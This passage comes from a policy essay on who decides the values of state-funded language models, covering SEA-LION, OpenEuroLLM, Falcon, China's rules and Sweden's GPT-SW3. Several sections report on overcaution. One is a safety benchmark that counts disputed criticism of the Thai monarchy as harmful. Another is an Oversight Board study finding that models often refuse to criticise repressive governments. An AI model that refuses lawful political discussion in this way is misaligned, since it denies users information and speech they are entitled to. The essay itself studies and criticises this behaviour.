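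- It can legislate. Chinese rules of 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard of 2024, developers test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and it should refuse at least 95 per cent of them.

The American and Chinese examples apply mainly to commercial products, but they show that a government can be specific about a model's answers.

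### From Singapore's research fund to AI Singapore

The National Research Foundation (NRF), a department of the Prime Minister's Office, funds SEA-LION and launched AI Singapore. The Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, are among the agencies that steer AI Singapore alongside the NRF, according to TechNode Global. In December 2023 IMDA started the National Multimodal LLM Programme with AI Singapore and the research agency A*STAR, which builds MERaLiON. The National Supercomputing Centre provides computing, according to A*STAR's *SEA LLM* (2023).

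The SEA-LION team had already published two small models by November 2023, when the Ministry of Communications and Information told Parliament, in *Developing Indigenous Capabilities for Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, that it was supporting SEA-LION because existing models served regional uses poorly. The S$70 million programme followed a month later and built on those two models. So the mandate partly confirmed what the engineers had already decided to do, and they probably had some influence on its wording.

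IMDA's public description, *National Multimodal LLM Programme*, says the programme aims to train AI specialists, build an industry that uses language models, and create a "trusted environment" through research on how the models work and how to govern them. The programme will also develop a base model grounded in the regional context. Officials have said little about values. A*STAR justified the project by pointing out that the region's "cultures, values and norms" differ from those of Western countries, and GovInsider's *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities* reports that the model is meant to account for the values related to the region's languages. Neither lists the values. IMDA's description has one line on the model's behaviour, which presents SEA-LION as safety-tuned for Southeast Asia and "aligned with human-curated data". A model could meet this mandate whether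 it praised or condemned almost any government in the region.

Members of Parliament have asked about Singlish, payment for writers and results, but not about this question. He Ting Ru, who asked about results in February 2026, wanted to know which indicators the ministry used. MDDI, as the ministry has been called since 2024, replied that scientists and engineers had learned to build and adapt models, that the Monetary Authority of Singapore and Indonesia's GoTo Group had developed applications with the two model families, and that these outcomes were in line with national strategy. The reply contained no indicators. Parliament is the forum that Bovens's definition requires, but it received a rather thin explanation. The People's Action Party has also held a large majority since independence, so a minister with a weak answer has little to fear from a vote.

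The programme's most public dispute was about training data. In March 2024 IMDA surveyed local writers, through the literary nonprofit Sing Lit Station, about using their works for training. Singapore Law Watch's *Singaporean writers object to IMDA using their works* reports that the writers objected, and Asia IP's *Singaporean writers reject use of their works to train LLM* (2024) sums up their answer as a firm no. The agency arguably didn't need to ask, since Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis. In May MCI (2024) told Parliament that researchers had so far used open government publications and records, and material that partners had provided for free.

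If the work of novelists and poets stays out of the training data while government records stay in, the model learns more about Singapore from officials and less from people who write about it critically. This can happen without any instruction from a minister, though the effect may be small because government text is a tiny part of SEA-LION's training data.

### How the team turned the mandate into tests and data

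In practice, AI Singapore defines "grounded in the regional context" mainly through SEA-HELM, a set of tests with a public leaderboard. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes five groups of tests: traditional language tasks, chatbot skills (such as following instructions), grammar, culture, and safety. Native speakers took part at each stage, and where possible the team used texts that people had written in the language, because translations lose cultural detail.

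Susanto and colleagues prefer to test a model's grasp of culture by checking whether it can handle everyday situations. Many other researchers compare a model's opinions with large international polls such as the World Values Survey. Susanto and colleagues call that method "top-down" because outsiders often choose the questions. For Filipino, they used KALAHI, a set of 150 prompts developed with people from the Philippines. This is a sensible way to test whether a model can handle situations such as a family gathering, but it gives the team little information about how the model treats the subjects on which citizens and governments disagree. The first safety tests covered only the detection of toxic language, and only in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino.

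By September 2026 the team had widened the culture and safety tests. Adila, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-LION-v4.8*, tested the newest version in seven languages. AI Singapore built this version on a model from the American company NVIDIA. The culture score now depends mainly on whether a model can work out how local things relate to one another. The safety score depends on whether it recognises requests and answers that people in the relevant country would find inappropriate. SEA-HELM's scores run from 0, for guessing, to 100. The table compares the larger version 4.8 model with the NVIDIA model it started from.

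| Language | Culture, NVIDIA model | Culture, SEA-LION | Safety, NVIDIA model | Safety, SEA-LION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burmese | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 53.1 | 71.7 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 48.8 | 67.9 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 41.5 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 18.8 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 50.2 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 35.5 | 50.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

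Culture scores rose in every language. Safety scores rose sharply in Tamil and Malay, barely changed in Thai and Vietnamese, and fell in Indonesian and Filipino. The overall score rose from 49.3 to 63.4. A minister who asked whether the model had improved would probably hear about that increase but not about the lower safety score in Indonesian, which has the most speakers of the seven languages.

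In the new model's extra pretraining, the team gave equal, heavy weight to instruction data in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Tamil and Vietnamese. It included no dedicated Filipino data, although the Philippines has well over 100 million people. The model's overall score in Filipino still improved, which Adila and colleagues attribute to what it learned from other languages, and they recommend adding Filipino text next time. The team also kept NVIDIA's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. In Khmer, Lao and Tamil, it produces about five times as many tokens as the earlier SEA-LION tokenizer, so a Cambodian user can fit far less text into a conversation. These choices determine whom a regional model serves well, but they look like ordinary engineering compromises, and nothing suggests that a ministry asked for them.

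### A safety rule that defers to local law

The team came closest to writing down political values when it built its safety tests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of a harmful request or answer on a list of 14 hazards from the American company Meta, which includes violent crime, hate and election falsehoods. It adds its own rule that a text must be culturally appropriate for people who live in the country, "in terms of tradition and regulation". Two of the five researchers work at Google, and none lists a ministry as an affiliation.

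Four annotators from the relevant country labelled each item in the part of the benchmark about generated content. They could mark an item as safe, harmful or "sensitive", meaning that it might upset some people without hurting anyone. Items without a clear majority were also labelled sensitive, as were just over half of the requests in this part overall. One example in the annotators' guidelines is a request for help with a letter to the King of Thailand that criticises the Thai government. Tasawong and colleagues report that annotators disagreed about criticism of the royal family. They point out that Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy but doesn't forbid criticism. However, the penalty for an insult is up to 15 years in prison, and courts have read the law broadly, so a cautious person may not rely on the distinction.

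The researchers wanted to test existing safety filters that could only answer "safe" or "harmful", so they had to give the sensitive items one of those labels. They counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive answers as harmful. A user may therefore ask for a critical letter, but if annotators disagree over the letter itself, a filter that lets it through loses points. The researchers call this choice conservative, and it may be for a company that wants to avoid trouble in Bangkok. But it also makes the caution that a contested law demands part of the definition of safety, even for a Thai student who wants to understand the arguments for reforming the monarchy.

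The word "regulation" has the same effect elsewhere. Vietnam's criminal code punishes propaganda against the state, and Myanmar's generals have criminalized many forms of dissent. An annotator who applied the rule literally would mark much peaceful criticism as harmful. The published guidelines don't show how often this happened, and most of the benchmark concerns customs, taboos and common crimes. But the rule gives governments that had no part in SEA-LION some influence over what counts as safe.

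The same group turned similar ideas into a product in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a family of filters that can block requests before they reach a language model and answers before they reach a user. They generated about 870,000 training examples for each regional language on 53 topics, including elections, protest, LGBTQ+ people and territorial disputes. A language model labelled each example ten times on a five-step scale, and the average determined whether the example counted as safe, sensitive or harmful. The model's instructions defined a harmful request as one that promotes dangerous or illegal acts, or that "disrespects/attacks cultural beliefs, identities, or practices". Under that definition, a feminist's attack on a traditional marriage custom could count as harmful. The group hired 32 native speakers to check 100 examples each, out of about six million. The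 speakers judged both the writing and the labelling to be poor in about 8 per cent of the examples they checked.

Mark Pereira, who heads partnerships for the model at AI Singapore, defends this approach. He told Thian, in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*, that some Southeast Asian values differ from those of the technology giants' models, and that views on safety differ from country to country. He also describes work with "culture owners", linguists and native speakers who contribute data and judge the model's answers. They make the model more accurate, but they advise as individuals, and there is no mention in the published descriptions of any power to overrule the team.

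### Neighbours who do not vote in Singapore

Singapore has about 3.6 million citizens, in a region of over 680 million people. A Singaporean who dislikes SEA-LION can at least write to her member of parliament, but a user in Surabaya or Cebu has no representative in Singapore's parliament.

Singapore funds SEA-LION partly for commercial reasons. Ong Chen Hui of IMDA told The Star, in *Singapore's RM244mil AI initiative to develop first large language model* (2023), that investing in regional languages would encourage companies to collaborate across borders. That is a legitimate use of Singaporean taxes, and its neighbours get a free model. But an interest in good business relations isn't the same as a duty to the people the model describes.

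The news site Context compared how the first SEA-LION, Llama 2 and GPT-4 described Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for three decades until 1998. The American models mentioned his human rights record, while SEA-LION focused on his achievements. Human rights specialists told Context that models trained on text from countries with strict censorship may repeat official narratives. Leslie Teo, who leads SEA-LION, objected that Western models have "a very particular West Coast American bias" and said his team was only trying to rebalance things.

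This was a single question to a small model that AI Singapore has since replaced several times, and nobody has produced evidence that it was instructed to flatter Suharto. Training data is the likelier cause, but it is hard to say whose view a corrected answer should reflect. In November 2025 President Prabowo named Suharto, his former father-in-law, a national hero. Survivors of the mass killings of 1965 and 1966, in which the army and its allies killed at least half a million people, see him very differently. If SEA-LION were accountable to Indonesia's government, it would presumably mention the honour first, whereas under Singapore's government its response would depend partly on how much Singapore valued good relations with Jakarta.

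Language raises similar problems within each country. According to a study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, people in the region speak over 1,200 languages, and rulers have used language both to unite nations and to divide them. The study finds little serious exchange between the engineers who build regional models and the non-technical people who understand the politics of language. Choosing standard Indonesian over Javanese, or deciding which Malay is correct, revives old arguments about who belongs to the nation.

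The best defence of Singapore's position is that nobody has to use SEA-LION. Its weights are open, so neighbouring countries can alter them. Indonesian companies built Sahabat-AI on top of SEA-LION, and Fulcrum reports that the Sahabat-AI project is working with the Indonesian government on a platform for citizen services. Malaysia's ILMU is a separate model built from scratch. In February 2026, delegates from over 100 countries adopted a declaration in Bangkok stating that countries need to create their own models if these are to reflect their "languages, cultures, and values". On that principle, the Indonesian government should govern Indonesia's model, while Singapore supplies components such as SEA-LION.

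This works for countries with engineers and money. Laos and Cambodia have less of both and are more likely to take whatever version Singapore releases. Even countries that adapt the model have no vote on the next SEA-LION. IMDA's description of the programme lists three Singaporean partners and no foreign government. A regional council with a say over language coverage and safety rules would be one remedy, but its members would include governments that jail their critics. Answering to more governments could therefore easily restrict what the model says about them.

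### OpenEuroLLM's grant and consortium

Nearly all the countries that OpenEuroLLM is meant to serve elect members of the parliament that approves its funding, which gives the European Union an answer to the problem of neighbours. The project began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and its co-leader at the launch came from Silo AI, a Finnish company that the American chipmaker AMD had bought the year before. The consortium has about 20 members, including supercomputing centres in several countries and companies such as Aleph Alpha.

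National governments have an indirect role in OpenEuroLLM through one of its partners, ALT-EDIC, a language technology body whose members are EU states.

The European Commission controls OpenEuroLLM mainly through the grant contract. It chose the project from competing proposals, and under its standard grant terms it can review the work, audit the accounts, and reduce or end the funding. The partners set the rules for their own decisions in a consortium agreement, a private contract that the Commission doesn't sign. Such agreements usually create an assembly in which each partner has one vote. A dispute over which texts to filter would therefore go to researchers and company staff, and the Commission would normally hear of it only if the dispute delayed the work.

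The standard terms require every grant recipient to respect basic EU values such as human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality and the rule of law, including the rights of minorities, and the Commission can cut a grant for a breach. But this clause is about how the partners conduct the project, so it would prohibit a university from discriminating against its staff but almost certainly wouldn't apply to a model's clumsy answer about face coverings.

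OpenEuroLLM groups its goals under openness, compliance with EU rules, and diversity. It promises to preserve "linguistic and cultural diversity" and to publish more evaluations of safety and of alignment with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It treats values mostly as a matter of covering enough languages and obeying the law, and it doesn't define a European view of any disputed subject.

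By early December 2026 Prelude 9B was the only official model. Only a fifth of its training mix is in languages other than English, although the project promises diversity. The decision probably makes technical sense, because most good text is in English and skills learned in one language carry over to others. But it also affects whose writing shapes the model, and the partners' mandate would have allowed several other choices. The more visible choices, about refusals and contested subjects, come with the next stage of training. The consortium has already published code for that stage, along with a tool that compares answers using judge models, whose instructions someone will have to write.

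### Legal duties and choices of value

Complying with European law does not prove that a model reflects "European values", though the two claims often appear together. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, which helps outsiders scrutinize the models. Developers of free and open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations.

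Prelude is far below the threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with nine billion parameters would need about 185 trillion tokens to reach it, five times as many as Alibaba used for the Qwen model behind one version of SEA-LION. The partners' only firm duties under this part of the Act therefore concern copyright and a summary of the training data. They could meet both with a model that praised Suharto, because neither duty covers the views a model expresses.

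Other laws limit what people may do with a model. A company that uses one to screen job applicants must not discriminate, and a chatbot's operator may be liable for defamation. These laws rule out some answers but don't determine which of the lawful ones a model should give. France, Belgium, Austria and Denmark, for example, ban face coverings in public, while Germany has no general ban. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the French law because it served the aim of "living together". In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the same law violated religious freedom. A European model could lawfully defend the ban, attack it, set out both rulings or decline to answer. The EU treaties list equality, tolerance, pluralism and freedom among the Union's values, and both sides in the French debate appeal to several of them.

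### Whether a government has specified an answer

IMDA's description of its programme, the Singaporean ministries' answers to Parliament and OpenEuroLLM's stated goals contain no instructions on how to answer contested questions. The nearest thing in Singapore is a testing exercise. According to Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models*, IMDA tested SEA-LION and three foreign models for regional bias and published the results in February 2025. The agency wanted models to reflect regional concerns "with sensitivity and accuracy". Few people would object to this standard of conduct, but it doesn't settle what a model should say about Suharto or the Thai king.

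The governments could still have given instructions that are not public. Consortia rarely publish the technical annexes to their EU grants, and an official can express a wish in an unrecorded meeting. On the public evidence, though, both governments have funded models in the name of regional or European values and left others to decide what those values are.

Some of this looks like deliberate restraint. MDDI (2026) told a member of parliament who asked in February 2026 about compulsory content filters for high-risk AI tools that testing standards were still developing, and pointed to its practical support for developers. The newest SEA-LION report carries a notice that its opinions are not those of the NRF. Lu and colleagues describe public institutes with a public mandate "while retaining technical autonomy". Such restraint has real benefits, since a model whose answer on Suharto came from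 a foreign ministry would be an instrument of diplomacy, and users would be right to distrust it.

Restraint, however, would require officials to know which decisions they were leaving to others. Nothing published suggests that a Singaporean minister considered the rule on "tradition and regulation", or the choice to count disputed answers as harmful. If a member of parliament asked about either, the ministry would have to find out from AI Singapore. The Commission would probably be in the same position if asked about Prelude's language mix. Parliaments can trace the funding to the team, but the team's reasons for its decisions about values aren't reported back to them. On values, this is closer to delegation without control than to restraint, even if nobody intended it.

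Researchers may also anticipate what their funders want and censor themselves without being told to. A team that depends on renewed public money has reasons to avoid embarrassing the state, and Singapore's law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections to statements they consider false. There is no direct evidence that these pressures have shaped SEA-LION. Its safety rule also defers to the laws of other countries, which suggests a wish to respect local norms more than fear of the government at home. But self-censorship is rarely documented, so the lack of direct evidence doesn't rule it out.

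Public broadcasting offers a better arrangement than having governments either say nothing about a model's values or dictate its answers. The BBC's charter and its agreement with the government require impartiality, its editors decide what goes into a bulletin, and a separate regulator, Ofcom, can rule against them. A ministry could require a national model to treat political disputes fairly and make its developers publish rules such as the one on local law, without intervening in individual answers. It would then have specific requirements to explain to parliament. OpenEuroLLM still has time to adopt this arrangement before its next stage of training. For SEA-LION, it would help Singaporeans more than Indonesians or Thais, who would have to complain to a foreign regulator.

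## A model owned by an emirate's government: the UAE's Falcon

Abu Dhabi's government owns the institute that makes Falcon, and members of the ruling family personally supervise it. The governments behind SEA-LION and OpenEuroLLM, by contrast, pay for models that other people run. Falcon's training records are therefore a good place to check whether state ownership puts a state's values into a model's training.

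### From the Ruler to the research institute

In May 2020, Abu Dhabi's Ruler issued a law creating the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the parent body of the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes Falcon. The law, published in the Government of Abu Dhabi's *The Official Gazette* (2020), places ATRC under the Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet, whose chairman appoints ATRC's board and secretary-general. ATRC sets research priorities in line with the government's "overall trends and aspirations", sends its strategy and budget to the Executive Council for approval, and reports to it every three months. It can also set up companies and laboratories. The law doesn't mention TII, so it doesn't establish who appoints the institute's chief executive.

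ATRC must explain itself four times a year to the Executive Council, which controls its money and top posts. On paper, this meets much of Bovens's definition of accountability, but the same man chairs both bodies. Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed became the first chairman of ATRC's board in 2020, appointed by his father, who then led the Executive Council. By 2024, the Advanced Technology Research Council's *Executive Board* page also listed him as Crown Prince and chairman of the Executive Council, so he had the power to decide whether to replace himself at ATRC. His father is now Ruler of Abu Dhabi and President of the UAE, and the emirate has no elected parliament that could question either of them.

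Largely the same people make the emirate's AI policy. In January 2024 the Ruler created a separate council for it, with his brother Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman and Sheikh Khaled as vice-chairman, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues law*. Zawya's *New council to develop and implement AI policies in Abu Dhabi* lists Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary-general and an adviser to the President, as a member. An instruction about Falcon's answers would have to pass through very few people, and nobody would have to publish it.

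### What the government wants from Falcon

At first, official statements were mainly about prestige and the economy. The Advanced Technology Research Council's *About ATRC* describes the council's purpose as making the UAE "a key technology player on the world stage" and helping it become a knowledge-based economy. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026) similarly describes the country as "asserting itself as a global AI builder".

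Culture became more prominent as TII developed Arabic versions of Falcon. In October 2026 it released Falcon-Emirati, a model for the Emirati dialect. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report from the state news agency, quotes Al Bannai on the need for technology that understands Emirati society and reflects its culture. He added that owning such technology leaves the UAE free to set its own priorities. He didn't say how the model should answer any political or religious question.

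Falcon's engineers wrote that they opened the weights of the first three sizes, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters, to support open science and help others build on the models (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*). Openness also brought publicity. In 2023 TII promoted Falcon's first place among open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them (Gulf News, *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals*). By April 2025 Falcon was outside the top 500. A government that wants foreign developers to admire its model has a practical reason not to fill it with praise for its rulers, because those developers can easily choose another model.

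TII released the two smaller models under the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, but Almazrouei and colleagues list a "Responsible use license" for the largest. *ATRC x TAMM*, a page from Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, describes that licence as royalty-free and based on Apache 2.0. Both descriptions can be right, since an owner can add conditions to Apache's text. Such conditions restrict what people do with the model without changing its answers.

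### The early models and the English web

The early models learned mostly from RefinedWeb, a dataset filtered from Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes how the dataset was made. Five of the paper's nine authors worked at LightOn, a French company, and four at TII.

- They blocked 4.6 million domains and gave every other address a score based on suspicious words in it. The targets were fraudulent and "adult" sites, a category that included pornography, violence and gambling.
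- They kept only pages that a language classifier identified as English, which left 48 per cent of the documents.
- They removed spam, repetitive pages and stray lines such as navigation buttons, which brought the total down to 23 per cent.
- They deleted duplicates and near-duplicates, and about 12 per cent remained.

Apart from the language classifier, the Falcon team avoided filters that learn from examples, because earlier research had found that these can introduce bias. The team called this approach "neutral filtering". It was not entirely neutral, since somebody had to decide which domains to block, but the team did not try to judge a page's opinions, unlike the Apertus team with its toxicity filter.

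State values are hard to detect in a training record because a rule that suits a model's owner may also be common practice elsewhere. The block on pornography and gambling is an example. Emirati law bans pornography and unlicensed gambling, but Penedo and colleagues list other web collections, made outside the Gulf, that also block sexual content. The block therefore doesn't show whether the owner influenced the filter.

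English web pages made up 76 per cent of the training data for all three sizes of Falcon, and pages in other European languages made up 8 per cent (closer to 11 per cent by the token counts printed beside that figure). The rest was books, code, technical writing and online conversations from sites such as Reddit. Arabic, the official language of the UAE, had no share of its own. This mix makes it unlikely that the government set out to teach Falcon its own view of the world.

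The published record on Falcon has two gaps. Almazrouei and colleagues deal almost entirely with pretraining and leave alignment, the stage that most directly shapes refusals, to later work. TII also published only 600 billion of RefinedWeb's roughly five trillion tokens, but an outsider could search that sample to see whether human rights reports about the UAE passed the filters.

### The turn to Arabic

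TII released its first Arabic version of Falcon in May 2025. In *Adapting Falcon3-7B Language Model for Arabic*, Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues (2025) took a Falcon model pretrained without Arabic and trained it on about 600 billion more tokens, 40 per cent of them Arabic. They excluded machine-translated text from this stage, partly to "minimize cultural bias", according to TII's launch post, *Introducing Falcon-Arabic*. The concern was that translated English would bring in foreign assumptions.

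Native text can bring official assumptions instead, especially if it comes from the news. Going by the published proportions for each stage, the model was trained on about 37 billion tokens of news, between 6 and 7 per cent of the total. Three-quarters of this came in the last stage, when engineers make smaller adjustments to the model as they finish training it. The paper doesn't separate Arabic news from English or name the newspapers. Its acknowledgements thank one colleague for crawling Arabic news and science websites, so that person may have chosen most of the sites.

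Much of the Arabic press is close to a government. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms* (2024) recounts that the owner of a Dubai newspaper dismissed most of its staff after it reported public discontent over energy prices. Emirati law also punishes insults to the country's rulers. Falcon-Arabic may therefore have picked up official accounts from its training data, as SEA-LION probably did about Suharto. A Swiss model trained on the same newspapers would pick them up too, so the cause would be the source of the text rather than the model's ownership.

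The later stages of training relied partly on foreign data and models. TII taught Falcon-Arabic to answer using 4.3 million examples, about 55 per cent of them in Arabic, from public collections and synthetic conversations that it made itself. One public collection, Bactrian-X, consists of machine-translated instructions with answers by ChatGPT, so the rule against translation didn't extend to fine-tuning. For preference alignment, the team again used public collections, made largely by foreign developers with the help of foreign models. The launch post describes this stage as teaching the model to prefer answers that people rate as helpful, safe and relevant, but doesn't specify which people. The public collections contain no special Emirati standard.

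Falcon-H1, a 2025 model family, covered 18 languages, including Arabic, and became the basis for the next Arabic version. Technology Innovation Institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes training on about 300 billion more tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and a multilingual mix. The team used new filters to select Arabic text for spelling, grammar and coherence, and added more dialect sources. The filters may favour text from newspapers and ministries over angry online comments, although the extra dialect text would work against this. The post does not name any preference data.

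| Model | Languages in the added or original pretraining | Main filtering rule | Fine-tuning and preference data | Stated cultural aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B, 40B and 180B (2023) | 76% English web; 8% European-language web; no separate Arabic share | Blocked domains, spam rules, duplicate removal | Outside the scope of the technical paper | None |
| Falcon-Arabic (2025) | 40% Arabic; 60% mostly English | No machine-translated Arabic | Public and in-house examples; public preference sets | Reduce cultural bias from translation |
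| Falcon-H1-Arabic (2026) | Roughly equal Arabic, English and multilingual text | Quality of Arabic spelling, grammar and structure | Described by task; preference sets not named | Cover Arabic as people use it |
| Falcon-Emirati (2026) | Emirati content, standard Arabic on Emirati heritage, synthetic dialect text | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement | Reflect Emirati society and culture |

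Falcon-Emirati has the clearest cultural purpose of the four. TII built it on Falcon-H1-Arabic and, according to Al Bayan, added Emirati writing, standard Arabic texts on the country's culture and heritage, and synthetic dialect text. A good deal of published writing on Emirati heritage probably comes from state institutions, and the founding rulers are central to it, so a model could absorb respect for the monarchy along with poetry and proverbs. The word "Emirati" also leaves out most of the country's residents, roughly nine in ten of whom are foreigners.

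The training record therefore gives little support to the idea that a state-owned model automatically carries the state's values. The same emirate owned the institute in 2023 and in 2026, but the data changed from mostly English web pages to material chosen for its Emirati character as the model's purpose changed. The later purpose makes official influence more plausible, and unfortunately the published information on fine-tuning has become less detailed over the same period.

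### What researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of how Falcon's Arabic models answer questions about religion, monarchy, human rights or regional politics. The closest evidence is about how an early English-language Falcon chatbot described Abu Dhabi, Falcon's home city.

In June 2023 a user noticed that a Falcon chatbot offered to tell him about Abu Dhabi, which he hadn't mentioned. He investigated in his spare time and published the results as *Falcon-Instruct-40b* (2023). He asked the model 40 questions about politics, inequality and other subjects for each of 14 places, repeating each question five times. He then replaced the place names in the answers with a placeholder and had a ChatGPT model classify each answer as positive, negative or neutral. Abu Dhabi had the lowest share of negative answers and Dubai the second lowest. Dubai also had the highest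 share of positive answers, followed by Abu Dhabi.

The chatbot's system prompt mentioned that TII was in Abu Dhabi, which could have explained the result. So he repeated the test with other places in the prompt, and Abu Dhabi mostly kept its position. This is good evidence that the prompt alone wasn't responsible, but it doesn't show that TII or the government was.

He compared two cities with 12 countries, including Russia, China and the United States. English writing often covers Dubai's hotels and skyscrapers and Russia's wars, so a model trained anywhere might describe Dubai more favourably. He tested no other company's model, and the ChatGPT classifier could have recognised some places from the details in the answers. TII had also fine-tuned the chatbot partly on Baize, a set of conversations that ChatGPT had with itself, so OpenAI's model may have influenced its tone. Putting the same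 40 questions to a model such as Llama, and adding Singapore and Hong Kong to the list, would have made the result much easier to interpret.

The published scores for the Arabic models cover safety and everyday culture. AraTrust, a test of 522 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, measures whether a model is truthful and avoids harmful answers. Falcon-Arabic's score fell from 85.4 to 82.6 after fine-tuning, although its scores on the other Arabic tests in the same comparison rose. *State-of-the-Art Arabic Language Modeling with Sparse MoE Fine-Tuning and Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2026) reports a score of 89.5 for the largest Falcon-H1-Arabic model. On ArabCulture, which tests knowledge of daily life across Arab countries, the chat version of Falcon-Arabic scored 65, while the two larger Falcon-H1-Arabic models came close to 80. A model that refuses to discuss a jailed dissident could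 still do well on both tests.

*The Geopolitics of AI Safety* studies how mentions of demographic groups affect refusals in seven models from different regions, including Falcon3-7B. It finds that the Western models have higher refusal rates for some groups. This evidence is useful, but it doesn't show whether a model defers to a king, which a model can do while treating every ethnic group alike.

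Research on other models also gives a reason to be careful about blaming the owner. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested ten models. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that they were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments. According to the Board's account of the findings, they were also more likely to advise against protest where the government restricts speech, and often mentioned legal or physical danger. The Board doesn't assume that developers intended this. If Falcon declined to criticise the UAE's President, its makers might have wanted to protect him, but the model might also have learned the same caution as models with no connection to any monarchy.

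TII's open weights allow a better test. Falcon-Arabic and Falcon3-7B have the same origin, so a researcher could ask both, in English, about Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist in prison since 2017, or about the UAE's part in the war in Yemen. A consistent difference between their answers would show what the Arabic training had changed. Asking Llama the same questions before and after similar training on Arabic text would help separate the effect of the language from the effect of the owner. The test would cost very little compared with training a model.

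### A value in law and influence through ownership

China's government regulates values more explicitly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, whether or not the state owns them. Article 4 includes a duty to uphold core socialist values. The Communist Party's official list has 12 of these, including democracy, freedom, equality and patriotism. On its own, this duty could justify almost any answer, and most of the words on the list could also appear in a Swiss charter.

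The rest of the article prohibits content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image, or undermines national unity. The 2024 technical standard includes refusal tests and also bars developers from collecting text from a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful.

Rules like these give outsiders a definite starting point for investigating a model. They have a date, so a researcher can compare models from before and after it. They also identify who must comply and which subjects matter, which makes it fairly easy to write suitable questions. If a chatbot refuses to discuss Taiwan's independence, a published rule would explain the refusal, but this isn't complete proof because the model may also have learned from a censored web.

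Influence through ownership leaves much less evidence. Sheikh Khaled could choose a cautious secretary-general, who could choose a cautious chief executive, and the engineers could then avoid sensitive material because they expected trouble. None of them would need to write a rule or even mention the monarchy. Falcon's answers might look exactly like those of a model trained on tourist brochures and polite ChatGPT conversations. To attribute them to the owner, a researcher would need internal messages, an employee's account, or a comparison of models that differed only in ownership.

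Because of this difficulty, a government can deny influence it has exercised, and critics can find propaganda in any friendly sentence about Abu Dhabi. TII could reduce the suspicion by publishing its preference data, a list of the news sites it uses, and any instructions from ATRC about content. A statement that no such instructions exist would also help, but under the present arrangement the only body entitled to check it has the same chairman as ATRC.

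## The case for leaving values to research teams: Sweden's GPT-SW3

The people who built GPT-SW3 answered mostly to one another, unlike Falcon's developers, who answer to a ruling family. A few researchers chose the Swedish model's data, filters and terms of use, and nothing on the public record suggests that a minister was involved. The three papers that describe the work have only eleven authors in total.

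### The argument for trusting the builders

Much of the case rests on the number of decisions involved. *The Nordic Pile* (Öhman, Verlinden and colleagues, 2023) describes the text collection behind GPT-SW3. Its source list has 35 entries, and the text went through 15 filters, one of which has 13 thresholds for repetition. One of the filters drops any page with at least one ellipsis for every ten words. *GPT-SW3* (Ekgren, Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, 2023) reports the 30 weights then set for different combinations of language and type of text. That makes more than 90 decisions before the model was trained on any example answers. A ministry that insisted on approving each one would either delay the work for years or sign off without reading them.

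Ministers could ask to see only the political decisions, but picking those out takes the same expertise. A list of supported languages looks like a technical setting but may exclude a minority, while a rule about swear words may have almost no effect. The people who work with the data every day are best placed to tell the difference.

Distance from ministers also protects a model from the government of the day. Sweden had three prime ministers between June 2021, when the team began to collect text, and December 2022, when it first shared models trained on that text. The third, Ulf Kristersson, took office with a plan for an official canon of Swedish culture, which many writers and academics opposed. If his culture ministry had controlled the training data, it could have given the canon extra weight, and the next government could have removed it. Nobody proposed this for GPT-SW3, and the team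 seems to have altered nothing through both changes of government.

### How Sweden protects broadcasters and universities

Sweden already pays for work that politicians may not direct. Its public broadcaster, SVT, works under rules much like the BBC's. Swedish law requires SVT to be impartial, and its programmes, taken as a whole, to reflect democratic ideas and the equal worth of all people. The constitution forbids officials to vet a programme before it airs. After it airs, any viewer can complain to the Swedish Broadcasting Commission, which can make SVT publish a ruling against it. University researchers have even more freedom. The law lets them choose their questions and methods and publish what they find, and they answer mainly to colleagues.

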